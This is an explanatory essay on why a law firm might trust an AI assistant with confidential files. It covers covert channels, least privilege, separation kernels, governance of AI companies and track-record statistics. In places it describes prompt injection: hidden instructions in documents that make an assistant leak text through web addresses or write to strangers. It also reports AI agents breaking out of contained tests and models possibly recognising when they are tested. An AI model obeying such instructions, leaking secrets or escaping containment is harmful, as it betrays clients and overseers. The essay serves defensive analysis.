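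The assistant's invoice shows how such a limit works. Suppose the vendor charges by use, to the nearest cent, up to $100 a day. Each day's charge can then take about 10,000 values, enough to carry 13 bits of information. Leaking a page of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about 600 days. If the vendor rounds each charge up to the next $10, only ten values remain, which can carry a little over three bits. A flat fee carries nothing. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether the merger is going ahead, so limiting a channel's capacity protects long documents much better than short, valuable facts.

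Lampson's definition also does not cover one of the firm's worries. It allows a program to pass any information to its caller, so an assistant can show a lawyer a document from the other side of an ethical wall without escaping confinement. To prevent this, the firm has to treat each client's matter as a separate caller and give it a fresh copy of the assistant that keeps nothing afterwards.

Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way of identifying every channel in even a moderately complex system. His six numbered examples covered the possibilities he could think of. An isolation argument for the assistant also relies on a list of channels that may be incomplete, so the engineers who make the argument should publish their list for others to try to extend.

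### Least privilege and separate compartments

Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. For example, an assistant summarising a lease needs to read only that lease. If it can't open the merger file, no bug, hidden instruction or careless request during that task can make it reveal what the file contains.

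A related principle is to refuse access unless a rule grants it, because this makes designers' mistakes visible. If they forget to give the assistant a file it needs, a lawyer will soon complain. If the policy instead allows access to everything except a list of forbidden files, nobody notices when designers leave a file off the list, because the assistant still works. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend small, simple protection mechanisms for a similar reason. Ordinary use doesn't reveal an unwanted route to the data, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line.

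By the early 1980s, designers of secure computers were trying to put all security decisions into one central program, the security kernel. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained why this went wrong, using the example of a program that manages a shared printer. The program has to read files at every level of secrecy and delete the less secret ones after printing them, but the kernel's rules forbid a highly classified program to alter less classified files, because it could leak secrets that way. Designers therefore exempted the printer program and others from the rules, so a proof that the kernel was secure no longer showed that the whole system was secure.

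Rushby proposed starting from separate machines joined by a few wires. One of his examples is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a network. One component handles the unencrypted text, another handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. The two outer components also have to exchange some routing information without encryption, so a second wire bypasses the encryption unit. The component that handles the unencrypted text is too large and complex to verify, and it might send that text down the bypass. Rushby put a small "censor" on that wire to limit such leaks by checking that everything passing along it looks like routing information. The censor is the only component that performs a task critical to security, apart from the encryption unit, which is treated as trusted hardware.

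Separate machines are expensive, so Rushby also described a separation kernel, a small program that makes one computer behave as if it were several. Each component should run as it would on a machine of its own. To show that there are no hidden connections between components, the verifier cuts the permitted ones by replacing each shared object with two separate copies, one for each side. If the components are then completely isolated, there were no other connections. A British government laboratory built a working kernel of this type that took up about 5,000 words of memory.

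A language model resembles the large component in Rushby's device because it holds the secrets and nobody can verify all of it. The firm can put the model in a compartment whose only exit is a small program that delivers finished memos to named lawyers. The program can easily check the address on each memo, but it can't reliably check the prose for hints or paraphrases of the secrets. A censor works best on rigid, predictable messages, so engineers should keep the assistant's unsupervised traffic as rigid as they can.

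### Why a small base is easier to justify

A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts whose failure would break its security guarantee. In Rushby's account, it included the kernel and all the exempted programs. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, added that a kernel that performs every trusted function tends to become large, complex and unstructured.

Size matters partly because larger programs have more bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. At that rate, an operating system of 20 million lines would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, and one of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30. A reviewer also has some chance of finding all the bugs in the smaller program.

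seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and it was the first whose code anyone proved correct mathematically. The original proof covered 8,500 lines of code. It took 11 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser says that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, the formal description of what the program should do. On that rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would have needed about 1,100 person-years. Splitting a program into *k* equal, independent parts would ideally divide the effort by *k*, since *k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, though real parts are rarely so independent.

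Further proofs show that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, which means stopping an application from learning information without authorisation. According to the seL4 project's site, the confidentiality proof now also covers 64-bit Arm processors. The proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, and they currently apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. They also don't cover information that leaks through timing, a covert channel of the type Lampson described half a century earlier.

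For the firm, a verified kernel would better isolate the assistant from everything else, but it would not control what the assistant writes to people it is allowed to contact. The guarantee also depends on everything else that handles the documents in readable form. If the vendor's backup system stores an unencrypted copy, that system is also part of the trusted computing base, even if the diagram omits it.

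### Why usefulness works against isolation

An assistant with no outgoing connection can summarise a contract, but it can't check whether a court overruled a case last week, send the summary to the client, or book a meeting. People increasingly want AI agents, which carry out a series of actions using other software. Each permission that makes an agent more useful also adds another way for information to leave the system.

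| Permission | What the firm gains | A new way for text to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Current law and news | The search terms |
| Send email | Letters that need no retyping | A wrong or malicious address |
| Remember earlier matters | Consistent drafting | One client's clause in another's draft |
| Run programs | Calculations on a client's accounts | A connection opened by the program |

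The web search is the least obvious risk, because people think of searching as reading. But an assistant that searches for two company names together with "merger approval" reveals to the search provider something the firm wanted to keep secret. A malicious document could also contain instructions for the assistant to visit a web address that includes a stolen sentence, so permission to read can be enough to send information out, as in Lampson's example of the locked file.

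Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when somebody with less access tricks it into misusing its own permissions. Heiser explains that seL4 guards against this with capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each grant access to a particular object. The firm could give its assistant one ticket for the client's file and another for the client's address, both valid for a single task. If the file contained a hidden instruction to write to a stranger, the assistant couldn't carry it out, because it would have no ticket for the stranger's address.

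Tickets help less when the task itself requires both access to secrets and contact with outsiders. If the firm wants the assistant to negotiate by email with the other side's lawyers, it must let the assistant read the client's lowest acceptable price and write to the people who should not learn it. Least privilege can't separate the two permissions, because the assistant needs both to do the job.

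The firm can still put a person between them. Rushby describes a military system, the ACCAT Guard, that passed messages freely from a less secret computer to a more secret one, but showed every message in the other direction to an officer, who decided whether to release it. A similar check would restore some isolation but slow the agent down, so a firm that bought the agent for its speed will be tempted to remove the check. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests that were supposed to stay contained, so even developers with strong reasons to isolate their systems can fail.

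### Separated powers, independence and commitment

Organisations can't put their staff in sealed compartments, but they can deny them means and motives in other ways. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, quotes David Hume's advice that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", though Hume was not claiming that everyone is one. A constitution that works with knaves in office will also work with honest people, so its designer doesn't have to tell them apart.

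Separating powers keeps any one person from having the means to abuse a system. If an engineer at the vendor can open a client's file only with a second key that an outside trustee holds, a dishonest engineer can't do it alone. Independence removes a motive for abuse, since a trustee whose pay and job don't depend on the vendor's sales has less reason to approve a request that would help sales. Motives can also change over time, and a binding commitment makes it hard for people to go back on a promise when it becomes inconvenient. The strength of such an arrangement depends on who can change the rule, who appoints the overseer, and what follows a breach.

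Central banks are the most closely studied case. A government that controls interest rates has a motive to promise low inflation and then cut rates before an election, because cheaper borrowing creates jobs for a while. Workers and companies learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this sort of problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In the version economists later developed, the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in employment, even though everyone understands what is happening. Handing the decision to people who don't face the election makes the promise of low inflation easier to believe.

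In 1997, the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates but kept the power to set the inflation target the Bank must meet. This insulates the choice of rate from ministers. Parliament can still repeal the arrangement with an ordinary law, ministers choose the governor, and the Treasury can overrule the Bank in an extreme emergency. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter, which is a mild sanction. The European Central Bank has stronger protection because a treaty forbids it to take instructions from governments, and every member state would have to agree to change the treaty.

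Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so the countries with low inflation did not seem to have lost jobs as a result.

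A correlation across 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that countries with a strong interest group opposed to inflation, especially the financial industry, get both low inflation and an independent bank. The British reform offers better evidence. Investors' expectations of long-run inflation, which economists infer from bond prices, fell when the government announced the reform, although the country's interest groups had not suddenly changed.

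Legal independence also differs from independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that a central bank's legal independence helped to predict inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better predictor. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021, and annual inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022, although the pandemic and energy prices also pushed it up. Someone judging an AI company's oversight board should likewise check what happened to members who opposed the company.

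The comparison between central banks and AI is limited because everyone can see a central bank's failures in the inflation rate, which statistical offices publish every month. No such figure exists for leaks that go undetected. An independent overseer of the assistant would therefore need powers of inspection that a central bank's critics do not need.

### What people outside can know about a structure

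Most clients will never read a trust deed or a kernel proof, but Nickel's two kinds of evidence, effective sanctions and independent parties who stake their reputations, can still give them sound reasons for trust. He points out that such evidence needs to cover only the institutions that make sanctions possible, not each thing that might go wrong. A certificate from a public authority that can punish failures would be enough. The client would learn from it why the vendor has an interest in protecting her and what she is entitled to expect.

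Nickel contrasts this with trust that rests only on friends' experience, which he calls brittle. For example, you might join a social network because your friends use it without trouble. One of them then tells you that a design flaw in the site exposed her private details, when in fact she had made a mistake herself. Your trust may vanish if your friends' experience was your only reason for it, but you might think twice before leaving if you also knew that an independent body had checked the site's privacy. The argument goes back to Plato, who said that true beliefs without reasons don't stay put.

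The example works because Nickel stipulates that the friend is wrong. If the site did have a flaw, the same certificate would keep people using it for longer. How stable trust should be therefore depends on how quickly the certifying body would discover a real fault and withdraw its approval.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, go further and argue that the public doesn't need to trust individual AI systems at all. Most people don't choose these systems and often don't know when they are dealing with one. The client whose medical report the firm uploads is in this position. They argue that she can instead trust the system of rules, regulators and auditors that decides which AI products are acceptable, much as patients trust medicine without testing each doctor.

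The model draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens and has three parts. People need signs they can recognise, such as a certificate with a settled meaning. They need norms, which become credible when people see violators punished. They also need to see that regulators have the power and resources to act, and that others check this power. Developers would document each system in a form that expert auditors can examine. Decisions about particular systems would accumulate as precedents, rather like case law, and lawsuits would add to them.

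Knowles and Richards even think that explaining to the public how an AI system works could reduce trust, because it suggests that people must judge the system for themselves. They would prefer that officials announce which harmful systems they have found and stopped. The paper is purely theoretical, and experiments would be needed to show whether such announcements reassure people or alarm them. It also concentrates on regulation that people can see working, but a regulator could be highly visible and still miss most leaks, and the client would have no way of noticing.

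### Who guards the guardians

Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, raised an objection to all such arrangements. People today must entrust money, property and decisions to strangers who act for them. Because those strangers may cheat, societies create guardians such as auditors, licensing boards and insurers. But the guardians are also strangers with power and private information. When they fail, people often appoint more, which Shapiro compares to throwing good money after bad.

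The law firm would face this problem as soon as it hired an auditor to check for leaks. The auditor has to know a secret to tell whether an outgoing memo reveals it, so the merger papers, which the vendor's staff might have read before, now have another possible reader.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege suggests a reply. They recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by separate people or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information. Banks use this method for safe-deposit boxes. The key holders still need oversight, but both would have to fail before the information was exposed.

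The reply works only if opening the file requires both keys. Suppose each of two parties independently has a 1 per cent chance of turning dishonest in a given year. If both keys are necessary, the chance that the pair could misuse the file is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If either party can open the file alone, the chance that at least one turns dishonest is almost 2 per cent, about twice the risk with a single party. Shapiro's objection is therefore right about an auditor who receives a copy of everything, but much weaker against one who holds one of two required keys.

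This calculation also depends heavily on the two parties being independent. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a shared pressure, such as a customer both depend on, corrupts them at once, the risk rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.51 per cent. A second guardian with the same employer as the first may add little protection.

Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, proposes that the people an institution serves can keep it honest through reputation, the same social pressure that keeps them honest with one another. This works only if those people can see what the institution's guardians do and the guardians care what they think. The proposal therefore suits a judge in open court better than an auditor who keeps quiet about a leak that nobody else can detect.

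A University of Cambridge text on trust and accountability accepts that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, and that measures against betrayal must in the end rest on trust. The chain of guardians has to stop somewhere, but a designer can choose where, and can prefer a point at which several parties with opposed interests would have to conspire to betray that trust.

### How AI companies bind themselves

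Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that partly separates control of the company from ownership. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees hold no shares and gradually gain the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. The trustees can replace directors if the company puts profit before its stated public mission. But a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

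Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of its business. The business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' profits. The foundation's board chooses its own members. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on safety and governance, so a public official outside the company can object if the company breaks them. At the time of the reorganisation, however, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so one group held both of the keys that Saltzer and Schroeder would give to separate people.

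Formal power can fail when it is used, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to appoint and remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff and investors.

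Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives outsiders little protection. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit and purpose. The law firm and its clients would have to rely on their contracts or on other laws.

A company's own safety policy is easier to change than its constitution. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a new version of the policy, in February, dropped the pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under earlier versions, the board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, so nobody outside had to consent. The pledge was most valuable when a pause would put the company behind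 its rivals, so it gave weak assurance if the company could withdraw it under that pressure. One can still defend the change on the grounds that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. California's SB 53 (2025) has a similar gap. The state can penalise a large developer for not following its published safety framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

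In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company could see things that a visitor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly stopped running. But a company can withdraw its pledge, and breaking it would mainly hurt the company's reputation. An evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can remove is like a central banker whom the president can dismiss. The pledges would bind the companies more tightly if someone else chose the evaluators and the evaluators could publish their findings without permission.

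Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks displeasing the president, which may be a serious threat to a firm that wants government contracts. But that threat depends on the president's interest in the accord, and the overseer would also answer to him.

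Illinois's SB 315 uses legislation to require independent audits. The companies can lobby over a statute, but they can't amend it themselves. State lawmakers can amend it, and Congress could override it. Legislation can also penalize missed or dishonest audits, which a voluntary accord can't do.

The reliability of even a compulsory audit depends on who hires the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen risked a reputation built over almost ninety years by vouching for the accounts of the energy company Enron, which also paid it large consulting fees. When Enron collapsed in 2001, its published accounts turned out to have hidden large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In response, Congress required a committee of independent directors to choose a listed company's auditor, restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect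 auditors.

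## Observed behaviour: how much a track record can prove

A firm that can't inspect its vendor's structure, or that doubts the auditor who did, can still look at what the assistant has done so far. To predict anything from that record, the firm has to assume that future work will resemble past work in whatever affects the chance of a leak. It also has to assume that the assistant is still the same one, because last year's model's record may be little help in predicting how a model installed on Monday will behave.

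The record can't establish either assumption. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because any such proof would have to assume that it will. In practice, people look for particular differences, such as a new language or a new model. If they find none, they can use statistics to work out how strong the record is as evidence.

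### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant has the same probability *p* of leaking on every document, and a leak on one document does not affect the chance of a leak on another. The probability that it processes *n* documents without a leak is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A record of 3,000 clean documents does not strictly rule out a *p* of 1 per cent, but an assistant with that leak rate would produce such a record less than once in a trillion attempts. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would have produced the record less than one time in twenty, so the firm can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is below 0.1 per cent.

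The bound for any *n* comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. With a single failure in the record, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

The vendor's two million documents without a known leak would put the leak rate below 1.5 per million if every leak were noticed and each document were an independent trial. If only one leak in ten would be noticed, the bound rises to 15 per million. A lack of independence weakens the evidence even more. If each document follows one of 400 standard forms, and the assistant either always leaks on a given form or never does, the firm has 400 trials rather than two million, and can conclude only that fewer than 0.75 per cent of such forms cause leaks.

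### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems must fail so rarely that no tester could observe them for long enough to confirm it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers the kind of software that flies aircraft, for which the target may be one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running side by side more than 340 years.

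The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but they too need excessive amounts of testing at this level of reliability. Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This helps greatly only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can assume they do, since different programmers may make mistakes on the same hard case, and that confirming it by experiment would take as much testing as before. A law firm that uses one language model to check another faces the same difficulty, especially if both models were trained on much the same text.

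Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a failure-free period. Suppose the firm starts by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After a time *t* without failure, it weights each rate in proportion to e^(−λ*t*), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted that long. Averaged over all the rates with these weights, the chance of surviving a further time *s* is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*.

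After three years without a leak, the firm should give even odds on another three clean years and odds of three to one in favour of a clean next year. To be 99 per cent sure of next year, it would need 99 clean years behind it. These results agree with "below 1.5 per million", though they sound much worse, because at about 670,000 documents a year, a rate of 1.5 per million means one leak a year.

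The even odds assume that the firm knows almost nothing else about the assistant. If the firm knows that the machine has no network connection, it can reasonably expect better odds, but most of its confidence then comes from the isolation. Flight software may well meet its target, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can often build a system to such a standard without being able to demonstrate that they have. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, a later paper by Littlewood, calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

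### How many miles prove a car safe

Driving has the best public statistics of any task that AI has taken over from people. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and RAND, where both worked, counted 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or 275 million, miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Paddock told Fortune (2016) that no developer had by then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

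Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the claim that a self-driving car injures people no more often than they do. Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because the two rates are so close. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent lower death rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes.

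### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for. Waymo still makes no separate claim about deaths, because it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference.

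Four million more miles wouldn't change that. The 275-million figure assumes a record with no deaths, but *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where a passing car struck and killed the rider. If that crash counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor standard because it covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

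The record is much stronger on injuries. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95 per cent. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about three of these crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With a count of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8. Even at 8.8 the reduction would be 85 per cent, so three crashes are enough here to show a large reduction.

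Waymo also sorts crashes by type and compares its own count with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

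Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those where another driver ran into a robotaxi. For some narrower crash types, the data don't show whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. For example, Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, but chance could explain the difference.

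All these reductions depend on the humans chosen for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90 per cent below the local benchmark, but the same rate would be only 66 per cent below the Phoenix one. The San Francisco benchmark was 7.25 in the figures Waymo published one quarter earlier, and has presumably fallen because the cars have since spread into quieter districts.

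Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The nearest substitute is a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference, but the study doesn't show how much sobriety explains.

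Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, although outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure. Waymo also had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, though the researchers had to judge which crashes those were. There were 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers, which probably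 makes its crashes milder.

The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal government. This comparison shows which types of crash are unusually common for driverless cars, but not whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Similarly, clients can't calculate a vendor's leak rate if it announces how many leaks it has had but not how many documents it has handled.

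The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than the drivers around it, on city streets without snow. It doesn't yet support claims about deaths or other companies' cars. Waymo itself doesn't always treat a clean record as sufficient. It paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix.

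### The record of a general AI model

An injury crash is fairly easy to recognise. But whoever keeps the track record of a general AI model has to decide what counts as success, and that decision can change the record completely.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long a human expert takes to do each one. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, then the highest on record. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older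 models, so it was an advance mainly for users who could tolerate frequent failures.

A law firm would want a much higher standard than 80 per cent. Extending the curve through those two points to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but the data don't support extrapolating that far. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

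The average can also mislead someone with a particular task in mind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has repeated one type of task a dozen times may be able to predict the next attempt better from her own results than from the published figure.

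The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 rose by 11 per cent and that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models hadn't changed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and METR now expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The newest models are also too capable for the test, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

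Models rarely keep the lead long enough to build a record like Waymo's. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the group's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in front of about seven weeks. A firm may keep using a model for years after it loses the lead, but a vendor that always installs the leading model would start a new record every couple of months. At the assistant's usual pace, it would process about 90,000 documents in seven weeks. If no leak occurred, that record would put the leak rate below 33 per million, a bound more than twenty times as high as the one from the full three years.

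### What a new version inherits

How much of the three-year record the vendor can count depends on what it has changed. If the program that decides which files the assistant can open is the same as before, that program's full record still applies. If the model has been retrained, its record of resisting instructions hidden in documents may not, because retraining can alter the model's tendency to obey them without anyone intending it.

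Versions of a model with the same name can differ a good deal. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that when GPT-4 was asked whether given numbers were prime, its March 2023 version was right 84 per cent of the time and its June version 51 per cent. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to a later model, GPT-4o, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Users who relied on either model could not have predicted the change from its record.

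Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, since dividing them would leave too few for each. To show that the next release is safe, it relies on a safety case rather than the pooled record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo completes it before the release and later uses the crash data to check the approval process. This is a reasonable way to carry a record from one version to the next, because the process can stay the same when the software changes. But each release counts as only one trial of that process. If a vendor has approved ten versions and none has leaked, the chance that the next one will leak could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

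Insurers can give an old record partial weight by estimating a rate as *Z* × (new record) + (1 − *Z*) × (old record), where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*). *n* is the amount of new experience, and *k* is the amount at which new and old should count equally. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to driverless cars whose operating conditions change.

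Suppose the old assistant misaddressed 20 drafts per 100,000, and the new one has misaddressed 10 in its first 10,000, a rate of 100 per 100,000. With *k* at 40,000, *Z* is 0.2 and the estimate is 36 per 100,000. With *k* at 2,500, *Z* is 0.8 and the estimate is 84. An insurer can choose *k* from how much similar fleets have differed in the past, but a law firm has little basis for choosing it, because nobody has measured how much leak rates vary between versions of a model.

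The firm can do better by testing the new version on old documents. If it finds no leak in 3,000 of them, the rule of three applies regardless of how the old version behaved. This assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as at work, which may not hold if it can detect that it is being tested. The firm also needs to know which version handled its documents, and the vendor may not disclose this.

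### Relying on what nobody understands

A track record is most valuable when nobody can explain how a system works, and some philosophers think it can then be enough to justify trust. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). A large simulation takes more steps than any person could follow, so a scientist can't justify its result by retracing the calculation. Durán and Formanek turned to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics. Under computational reliabilism, their version of the theory, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

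Under computational reliabilism, four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a process is reliable. Developers can test the program against its specification and against measurements of the world, and they can check whether different models of the same thing agree. They can also look at the history of similar methods, including the failures, and draw on the judgment of experts. Only the history is a track record in the narrow sense, so computational reliabilism requires more than a long run of good results.

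Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Trials showed that the drugs helped, and that was reason enough to use them. London adds that medical theories are often wrong, so an explanation can be a worse guide than a trial. An example from heart medicine supports him. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict death. A large trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took the drugs died more often than those who didn't.

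The main objection is that a process is reliable only for some class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. Suppose the assistant has leaked 10 times in 100,000 documents, and all 10 leaks came from the 500 documents that two clients had drafted jointly. The leak rate is 0.01 per cent for documents in general and 2 per cent for joint drafts. If the next document is a joint draft in Portuguese, the firm wants the rate for that narrower class, but it may have seen only 60 such documents. Even if none of those leaked, that would show only that the rate is below 5 per cent. Narrowing the class makes the rate more relevant to the next document but less precise, because there are fewer cases to estimate it from.

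London's own proposal reduces the difficulty by restricting each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. The restriction is better suited to a program that reads X-rays than to an assistant with many uses.

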